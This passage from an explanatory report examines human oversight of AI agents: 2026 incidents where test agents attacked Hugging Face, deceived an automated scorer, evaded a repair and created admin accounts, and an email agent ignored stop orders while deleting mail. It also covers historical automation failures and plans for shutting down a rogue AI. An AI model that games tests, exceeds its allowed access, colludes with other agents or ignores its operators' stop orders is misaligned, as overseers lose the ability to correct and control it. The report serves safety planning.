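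The maintainer had several advantages. Code enters such a project only if a maintainer accepts it, so doing nothing was safe. On 27 June, by contrast, the agents would carry on unless OpenAI's responders or someone else intervened. The maintainer also had only one proposal to examine, could take as long as necessary, and had good reason to be suspicious of strangers offering code. Someone approving an agent's fiftieth request of the afternoon can still refuse it, but has none of the other advantages.

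But we can't infer much from one refusal about how often maintainers would refuse. An agent that fails with one project can try another, and it needs to succeed only once. UK AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. In another case, a member of the public suspected that some code was malicious and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

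The institute found no resulting real-world harm. It is now building monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during tests, and it will require a specific justification for internet access. Like OpenAI, it wrote the account of its own conduct, but it plans an independent review by METR.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February, Summer Yue saw an agent's deletions as they happened, but the agent ignored the messages she sent from her phone, and she had to reach the computer to stop it. Her case involved no delayed alerts, missing monitors or confusion between teams.

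Yue stopped the agent with a switch outside it, after the orders she sent through the agent had failed. She would probably have lost far fewer emails if she could have cut off the agent's access to her mailbox from her phone.

She also had less control than she thought, even before anything went wrong. She believed the system needed her approval before it acted, but in practice she could only monitor it and step in, and she had no sign of this until the emails started to disappear.

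OpenAI's new rule would not have helped Yue. It covers watchers who don't notice a problem, don't understand it or hesitate to act, but her only problem was that she had no working switch within reach. UK AISI's staff had excellent switches, but no alarm alerted them in time. An organisation that learned from only one of these incidents could easily fix the wrong part of its own supervision.

### Was this rogue AI?

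People disagree about how alarming the attack on Hugging Face was. Cotra felt that it was "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, and was struck by how many agents cooperated, how ambitious their projects were, and how far they went to deceive the automated scorer. The technology writer Glyn Moody and the economist Samuel Hammond object to calling it rogue AI.

Cotra's percentage is better understood as a statement about how much changed in six months, as publicly known cheating went from single agents tampering with their tests to hundreds of agents attacking another company together. It isn't a measurement, because nobody knows how much would have to happen before a takeover or whether progress toward one is steady. She also warns that future agents could hide their activity better, which might make the next warning sign less clear.

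There is strong evidence that the agents knowingly did what their controllers didn't want. Their instructions were to solve each task only in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that the attack was part of its task, and many that acknowledged it was not. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Another agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

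That quotation also shows why some people resist the word "rogue". The agents were trying to pass a test, and the test was badly suited to them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They make up 22% of the test but, according to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be highly persistent, and had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy. Calling the result rogue AI could draw attention away from these human choices, and from the decisions to continue on 27 June and to resume on 7 July.

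The agents also showed some restraint. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Forlini that every destructive request the agent made to the company's cloud systems used a mode that only simulates the action. When Hugging Face cut the agents off, some of those remaining just noted that their access had stopped working, and one decided to wait for the service to recover. An AI trying to harm people or seize power would probably have behaved differently.

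The attack was a serious case of misalignment, because the agents clearly pursued their own course against their controllers' wishes. It was a borderline case of rogue AI, because a rogue AI must also resist or evade correction, and it is unclear whether these agents did. Agents found a new way out after OpenAI had closed the old one, which looks like evasion. But many of them had started running after that repair, and there is no sign that they understood it as an attempt to correct them. OpenAI also doesn't describe any of them resisting when staff shut them down.

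Whether a faulty test or a hostile system caused an incident makes little difference to a watcher who has just received an alert. The responders on 27 June could not have known which they were dealing with, and stopping the run would have been the right response to either. The cause matters more afterwards. If the test was to blame, developers can mostly solve the problem by writing better tests. But OpenAI found that the main model tried to use forbidden tools more often as training went on, because doing so sometimes earned a reward. UK AISI found that some of its agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

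Both tests ran with reduced safeguards, so their results are hard to apply elsewhere. OpenAI's agents lacked the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviewer that customers' agents have. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that giving a model the usual instructions and software could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. A company that uses these products for ordinary work should not assume that its agents will behave like the ones tested in July. But AI developers routinely switch off such safeguards to test what their newest models can do. The people supervising those tests are watching the most capable agents under the fewest restrictions, and in July they missed what was happening.

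## Accidents and near misses with older automated systems

OpenAI and UK AISI wrote the main accounts of how their own staff behaved in July. For two well-known failures of older automated systems, government investigators wrote the accounts instead. A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a trading firm lost more than $460 million in 2012. In a third case, a famous success from 1983, a Soviet officer correctly judged a warning of nuclear attack to be false. In all three, one person or a small team was the safeguard against harm from an automated system. None of the machines had aims of its own, so the cases show how people supervise systems that are not trying to evade them.

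### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself around a set route in Tempe, Arizona. A single operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car, travelling at 39 miles an hour, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

The sequence below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board had the car's sensor data and video of the operator.

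| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but predicted no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Found her partly in the car's path and planned to steer round her | Looking down |
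| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turned the steering wheel |

Uber's car detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but its software discarded the record of her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from crosswalks, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

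Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert her. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a collision, the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact. When the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian.

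The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research organisation also staged the crash with a dummy. A standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

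The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took the wheel within three seconds. But she failed to notice a problem when the car gave no alert.

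When the driver began her training, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to the driver. A new tablet had made the recording easier, and the change let Uber run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The NTSB thought that a second person might spot a hazard and that their presence reminded the driver of her duties. In Skitka's experiments, pairs of students missed as many events as students working alone, which gives some reason to doubt the first benefit. The second seems more likely to have mattered here, because the driver would have found it harder to watch television for half an hour beside a colleague who knew it was forbidden.

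Uber also had a camera pointing at each operator, but supervisors rarely checked the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators on video breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the operator was distracted by her phone and failed to monitor the road and the car. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively, and doing too little to protect against automation complacency, and it attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

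Although this puts the watcher first and the company second, which might look like the "moral crumple zone" that Laux described, the board addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations, including Uber, Arizona and the federal road safety agency. Telling one operator to put her phone away would not have restored the second operator or the Volvo brakes. When Uber resumed testing, it brought back both, ended the one-second delay, and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. It reported no increase in false alarms from ending the delay, though by then its cars were driving at no more than 25 miles an hour.

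### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Staff at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroking firm, had much longer to act than the operator in Tempe, who had a few seconds. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, gives the fullest account. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

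Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and had not tested the function again. The new code reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on.

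On the morning of 1 August, new orders activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept buying and selling because it received no instruction to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced some 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's own systems had sent 97 emails to a group of staff. The emails named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed them as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Even someone who read one might not have worried, since "disabled" could suggest that nothing was left to do.

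When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that would stop the trading. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alerts, so whoever was watching had to know the limit already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, and the account combined trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position came from.

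The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They tried the natural step of undoing the latest change, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This left the old function to handle orders on those servers too, so the attempted repair spread the fault from one server to all eight.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The firm did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, triggered when losses passed a limit. Disconnecting the router would have interrupted legitimate business as well, since it normally handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. That may have made repairing the router seem more attractive than stopping it. The faulty trades cost Knight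 more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute they continued. The firm also paid $12 million to settle the case, as the SEC (2013) announced.

In an earlier incident, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether its other systems could also send out faulty orders. OpenAI's repair of 5 July 2026 was similarly narrow.

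### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that received data from satellites watching American missile fields. A siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The system rated the warning as highly reliable. More reports followed, bringing the total to five missiles, and the display changed to "MISSILE ATTACK" (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). Petrov had to judge whether the warning was real and inform his superiors.

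There were no missiles. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensors, which registered it as the glow of rocket exhaust. The sun, the base and the satellite happened to line up that night.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five. Neither radar nor telescopes confirmed the launches. He had also spent weeks debugging the main computer and knew that the system was unreliable. According to Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, even the warning's top reliability rating made him suspicious, because the system shouldn't have been able to give that rating under those conditions.

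The missing radar confirmation was the kind of independent evidence McDermid recommends for anyone supervising a machine. But Petrov was far from certain. According to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), he later put the odds at "50/50", and he could relax only after about 23 minutes, when the missiles should have landed.

Accounts differ on what he did. Chatham House and Korducki say he reported a false alarm to his superiors. Sweeney writes that he decided not to notify them, and Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". All agree that he did not confirm an attack.

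The larger dispute is over how much depended on Petrov, since the warning may have reached his superiors anyway. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on an interview he gave to The Washington Post, states that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. Forden and colleagues thought this possible, because Petrov's account suggested that the general staff were calling him for more information.

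It is also unclear whether anyone would have launched missiles if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Chatham House believes the false alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war, given the fear and mistrust of that year. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who co-wrote the 2000 article, disagrees. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he told Korducki. Several levels of command stood above Petrov. Podvig says the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command that made a launch order possible, and would have given the order itself only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

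Podvig describes Soviet procedure convincingly, and Chatham House also accepts that the Soviet Union probably did not plan to launch on a warning alone. But frightened people don't always follow procedure. Less than four weeks before Petrov's false alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard after taking it for an American spy plane. Petrov probably reduced the danger that night, but he was probably not the last barrier against nuclear war, so his case is weak evidence that one person can safely be the last barrier.

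Petrov believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. We can't test that, but he was on duty that night only because he was covering for a sick colleague. His superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him over paperwork and moved him to another post, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. Petrov thought that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people who built the system. An organisation that treats a correct decision like his as an embarrassment gives other officers a reason to accept the system's warnings.

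### The three cases and the seven conditions

| Condition | Tempe | Knight Capital | Petrov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | Only about a second before impact | Not from the emails, but yes once trading began | Yes |
| Understands | Too late | No | Correctly, but without certainty |
| Decides to act | Yes, too late | Chose a repair over an immediate stop | Chose not to confirm an attack |
| Has authority | Yes | Unclear, for lack of a procedure | Yes, to judge the warning |
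| Has working means | Yes, the brakes and wheel | No ready way to halt the router | Needed only to withhold confirmation |
| Acts in time | No | No | Yes |
| Free of deception, pressure and bypass | Yes | Yes, though the monitoring screen lagged | No: he was under pressure, and the alert may have bypassed him |

More time did not lead to better decisions. Knight's staff had an hour and a half of warnings and then 45 minutes of visible trouble, but most of that time passed before anyone knew there was a problem. Petrov decided in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine.

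A clear alarm made more difference. Petrov couldn't have missed the siren, and the operator in Tempe answered an alert in three seconds. But an organisation that relies on alarms instead of people's attention still needs somebody or something to detect the problem first. Uber's software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the crash, and its monitoring depended on the same mistaken classifications that caused the danger.

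An intelligent opponent would make all of this harder. Sunlight on clouds set off the Soviet false alarm by accident, but an enemy who knew that the officers dismissed small attacks could have started with a small one. A rogue AI could exploit its watcher's expectations in the same way. The trades from Knight's router were in plain view, but the staff still could not quickly work out where they came from.

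### Stopping by doing nothing

Petrov succeeded by declining to give his superiors a reason to launch, because Soviet missiles would stay in their silos unless people decided to fire them. Uber's operator and Knight's staff, by contrast, had to interrupt a machine that was already on a dangerous course, and the harm would continue if they did nothing.

Petrov is a poor model for a person watching an agent that acts by itself, although people often cite him as proof of the value of human judgement. Like the operator in Tempe, that person must notice the problem, choose a response and carry it out while the agent keeps working. The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code was in a position like Petrov's.

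Scepticism like Petrov's could even be harmful when an AI system turns against its controllers. Petrov saw an alarming signal, thought of an innocent explanation and decided that the alarm was false, which prevented a missile launch. OpenAI's on-call staff did much the same on 27 June 2026 when they let the hacking test continue, which left the agents running.

The two decisions also differed in the consequences of a mistake. Forden and colleagues explain that the Soviet satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes' warning of an attack, while radar might give 15. If Petrov had been wrong, radar should still have picked up the missiles, though his superiors would have lost up to 15 minutes of warning. OpenAI's staff found out what they had missed only eight days later. A watcher can dismiss a doubtful alarm more safely if an independent source will soon reveal a mistake.

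People who have to act can also choose the wrong action, as Knight's technology team did. The operator in Tempe had a simple, familiar response, braking, but Knight's staff had no equivalent. OpenAI's new pause rule aims to provide a similarly simple response for AI agents.

An organisation can sometimes put its watchers in Petrov's position by requiring approval for an agent's most dangerous actions, or by making the agent halt unless somebody regularly renews its permission to run. Doing nothing then stops the agent. This works only if people withhold approval when they are unsure, but the testers approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted. It also assumes that a halted system is safe, which would not be true of the autonomous ship.

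### What the records leave out

These cases can show how supervision fails or succeeds, but not how often. People investigate disasters and retell dramatic rescues, but almost nobody records the routine times when an operator braked and drove on.

Selective reporting can make human watchers look much less reliable than they are. Suppose watchers face 1,000 dangerous situations and handle 990 successfully. If investigators write up all ten failures but only one in 500 successes, the published record will contain ten failures and about two successes. Someone who relied on it would conclude that watchers fail five times in six, when they actually fail once in a hundred.

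In 1979 and 1980, computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, produced several false warnings of Soviet nuclear attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that US bomber and missile forces took alert measures in response. In one case, according to Sweeney, the computers reported 2,200 incoming missiles, but checks against radar and satellites showed that there were none. Podvig describes false alarms as relatively common on the Soviet side too, with established procedures for checking them.

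All the known false alarms of nuclear attack ended peacefully, which is encouraging for human checking. But this record is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a less destructive technology, because a single failure might have started a nuclear war and left far fewer people to study the statistics.

Records also leave out lapses that happen to do no harm. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator in Tempe looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. At the speed limit, a car would travel more than 500 metres in that time. Nothing happened, and we know about the lapse only because investigators watched the video after the crash. She had completed the route 73 times, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. We can't judge how good the operators were from one death in 50,000 trips, because we don't know how often the car needed them to intervene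 or how often they were looking away when it didn't.

When Uber's operators took over from the car's software, a tablet asked them to mark whether the situation had been critical. Those entries would have shown how often operators rescued the car, and the inward-facing videos how often they were watching. Uber could have combined these records with the car's sensor data to estimate how reliable its operators were before anybody died. An organisation that supervises AI agents could keep similar records, but it would also have to review them, which Uber's supervisors rarely did with the videos.

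## Plans and exercises for stopping an AI that its operators no longer control

When the operator of Uber's test car looked away, nobody else could brake. An organisation that loses control of an AI agent may have more chances to stop it, because other people can still close the agent's accounts, disconnect its network or cut its electricity. Where the agent is running by then mostly determines how many of them have to act and how quickly they can agree to do so.

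### From one process to many owners

A watcher or an on-call engineer can stop a single running program without help. Once an agent has started other programs elsewhere in its organisation, security staff and system administrators have to find them all and cancel every password and access key those programs hold. OpenAI's staff had to do this in July 2026, and at first they missed one version of the models.

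Stopping an AI gets much harder if copies run on computers rented from other companies, because the developer can't shut those computers down. Each hosting company can shut down only its own machines, and first has to work out which of its customers is the AI. If 20 companies each host a copy, and each independently has a 95% chance of removing it in time, all 20 succeed only about 36% of the time. A single surviving copy might spread again. People in many countries might also hold copies on their own machines, as they already do with models whose weights developers have published. Nobody has a full list of these people, and some might refuse to help.

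| Where the AI is running | Who can stop it | How many people have to act |
|---|---|---|
| One process | The watcher or an on-call engineer | One |
| One organisation's systems | Security staff and administrators | A team, perhaps dozens in a large company |
| Rented computers | The hosting companies, or courts that can give them orders | Staff at every company with a copy |
| Computers with many owners | Every owner, or whoever runs the networks and power they share | Unknown, possibly thousands |

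Agents have already broken out of the environments meant to hold them and into other people's systems, but full escape was still hypothetical in October, as Sourbut notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still running in OpenAI's tests, so OpenAI could still shut them down. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) thinks that if an AI had spread too far for people to stop it at one data centre, it would be unlikely to be running in only two or three.

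### Cutting the electricity

People often suggest cutting an AI's power as a last resort. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could legally do this quickly. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

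A court order might not work either. Officials would have to find the right building, and data centres have their own backup power in case the grid fails. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. An official could therefore have the authority to stop a system, which is the fourth of the seven conditions, but lack a working means of stopping it, which is the fifth.

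The company that runs the data centre is in a better position to shut down its machines, since it knows where they are and controls the backup power. An advance agreement with the company may therefore be more useful than a new legal power to order a blackout, provided the company is willing to act.

### RAND's three last resorts

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied what a government could do about a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

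The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can burn out electronics on the ground. The aim would be to destroy the computers the AI runs on, or at least their power supply. A single warhead produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

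Nobody knows how much equipment the electromagnetic pulses would disable. A windowless, metal-sided building weakens a pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. The pulses would probably also cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

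The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer thinks the most feasible target may be the directory that converts website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other computers keep copies of the directory's records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI that used numerical addresses wouldn't need the directory. The largest network operators could instead stop announcing routes for traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States.

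The remaining method is to disconnect equipment by hand. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 most important exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some. Disconnecting every exchange would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Any of these shutdowns would disrupt finance, public safety and traffic control, and would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the machines it occupied, while organising that work without the internet.

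Vermeer's third option is to use AI against AI. One kind of program would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. These would do less damage to society than the other options, and the hunter could have data centres at its disposal while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But both are speculative, and a hunter with enough freedom to succeed might itself escape control. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options, but doesn't think any of the three is reliable, and concludes that preventing such a crisis is imperative.

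Vermeer's pessimism depends partly on how capable the AI is. A more capable one might find new routes through a damaged network, while a less capable one might be stuck without the directory. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, but says they would probably be better whenever people can identify specific targets.

### Noticing before it spreads

Local measures are useful only if somebody notices the problem while it is still local. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an essay for IST, that AI companies moved quickly to restrict their agents after the incidents of summer 2026, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. UK AISI's experience in July supports this, since its staff stopped the runs quickly once alerted but had missed some of the agents' earlier activity. UK AISI and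 OpenAI have since been improving their live monitoring, so the gap may be narrowing at both organisations.

A year before those incidents, RAND had warned of similar problems in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The report found that detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Governments and companies had no shared framework for judging the warning signs and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Somani and colleagues warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone detected the danger. They recommended a shared definition of loss of control, and suggested that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect employees who raise the alarm.

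The definition of loss of control matters because a response plan needs a trigger. A US Senate bill of September 2025 would have the Department of Energy evaluate loss of control as a possible AI incident. As IST summarises it, the bill's definition includes a system that behaves contrary to human instruction, as Summer Yue's email assistant did. Using that definition as the trigger would activate an emergency plan constantly. Gruetzemacher uses the much narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. A plan triggered only at that point would start too late.

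Outsiders might detect some cases that developers miss or keep to themselves. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and open-source investigation, and listed 12 kinds of trace that an AI might leave. They prioritised conversations that users post online, unexpected connections or copying between computers, and mismatches between what an AI tells its operators and what it does. Their interviewees also considered it a warning sign if an agent did far more than its task required.

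Bollinger and colleagues think the best place to watch for a loss of control is the small group of cloud companies that run the most advanced models, because an agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of them for every step of its reasoning. But much of that traffic is visible only to the companies, and an AI that ran its own weights on its own hardware wouldn't need to contact them. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and they had no confirmed incident on which to test their methods.

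They expect trouble sooner from a legitimately deployed agent that exceeds its limits. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, working on a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The damage was under way before customers noticed anything.

### Deciding how much to shut down

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into classes by how much disruption they would cause. Class 0 covers anything up to shutting down a single data centre, which a developer might do without outside help. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by disconnecting networks or whole regions of a cloud company's computers. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity on a wide scale, and would probably affect billions of people through the loss of food, water and medical supplies. Each step up needs approval from a higher authority, with Class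 2 requiring the highest political approval. Gruetzemacher does not name the officials who would hold these powers.

The right method also depends on whether the AI is working against its controllers. If automated systems have set each other off, as in a stock market crash driven by trading programs, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers. These stop everything automatically and are easy to reset, like a trading halt or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. If an AI resists, officials would instead escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher doesn't cover detection in the framework, and acknowledges that telling the two kinds of incident apart is an important unsolved problem. OpenAI's responders could not have told them apart on 27 June.

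Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would cause. The rule should also account for the chance that the alarm is false. If a shutdown costs $1 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage in a real incident, it is worthwhile on average as long as the alarm has more than a 0.1% chance of being real. If the shutdown costs $500 million, the chance has to exceed 50%. Organisations can therefore automate cheap shutdowns, or let a junior employee order them on a suspicion, but expensive ones need evidence that may take too long to gather.

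Gruetzemacher admits that officials may not get firm evidence quickly, and raises the possibility of defaulting to Class 2 measures if nobody can reach the people in charge of the infrastructure. That default would be extremely dangerous, because an ordinary communications failure might set off a catastrophe. Stopping by default makes sense for a single test run, where a false alarm does little harm.

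After containment, people have to remove the AI before they restore what they shut down, or the crisis may begin again. A hostile AI could leave dormant copies behind, and an inactive AI is hard to distinguish from one that has been removed. But the shutdown does more damage the longer it lasts. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while staff check them. Replacing all the network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

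### Exercises with officials

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times to test how officials might respond to losing control of AI. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the organisers told them that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

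The participants' biggest difficulty was deciding whom to blame. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to confront it, but if a rogue AI had, they needed China's help. They thought it would be very hard to do both. The later attack on Hugging Face made this problem look plausible, though on a smaller scale, because the company could not say at first whose agents had attacked it.

Participants in all four runs also wanted to shut down infected machines, but thought the government was poorly equipped to do so. They didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable or how to take it offline safely, and recognised they would need help from the machines' manufacturers, including foreign ones. Those in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to organise a response. They found no ready plan for identifying infected systems and shutting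 them down. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

Of the 50 people who took part, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in a single run. The other 33 were analysts, so the results are weaker evidence of how a real government would behave than the setting suggests. The exercise also left out much of what would make a rogue AI difficult to deal with. Participants were told after one week what was responsible, and the AI did not respond to anything they decided. Exercises like this can expose missing plans and disagreements between departments, but they can't show whether a shutdown would work against an AI that was trying to prevent it.

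Other exercises have shown why officials might hesitate. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, governments had no trustworthy way to assess a model's risks and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against a strategic asset would also have meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting political and economic damage. IST ran two exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident to test whether there was a gap in policymakers' knowledge of the consequences. It reported that there was, but not how it measured the gap. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation held on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington.

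Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies were also preparing for a public backlash. Those preparations might help a company explain a disaster, but a company can make them without practising switching off an AI system.

Some governments and institutions have started to plan. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Chatham House recommends procedures that international organisations could activate without waiting for states to agree. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. This would speed up the response to a crisis but would not stop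 the AI system causing it.

### What a prepared organisation does

An organisation can do its most useful preparation while an AI still runs only on the organisation's own systems. It needs named people who may stop an agent without asking permission, with at least one of them reachable at any hour. Knight Capital's staff lacked clear guidance of this kind, and tried to repair a faulty system instead of disconnecting it. People with this authority also need to know that a reasonable false alarm won't harm their careers, or they will wait for proof.

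Developers should also hold regular training exercises, as Somani and colleagues recommend. A good drill would stop a real agent without warning, time the response and search for anything still running. Someone could also play a rogue AI that tries to hide, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, to provide the opponent that tabletop exercises lack. Even so, 30 successful drills in a row would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 10%, and a real AI might be better at hiding than the person playing it.

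Some stops should work without waiting for a person to respond. OpenAI was building one for its tests, and Gruetzemacher proposes that robots should need regular authorisation from equipment under human control to keep running, with a hardware check that software can't override. If a circuit-breaker fails, Gruetzemacher wants the system to disconnect. The drawback is that an ordinary network fault can then stop machines that are working properly. That is acceptable in a warehouse, but an operating theatre or the autonomous ship would need a safe state to fall back on.

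An organisation also needs several ways to cut an agent off, such as ending its processes, cancelling its credentials and disconnecting it from the network. If each works 90% of the time and their failures are independent, at least one of the three will work 99.9% of the time. But if all three rely on the same administrator accounts, and there is a 5% chance that the agent controls those accounts, the chance that at least one works can't exceed 95%. This is a realistic worry, because OpenAI's agents created their own administrator accounts in July. At least one cut-off should therefore be physical, or controlled by someone outside the organisation, such as its hosting company.

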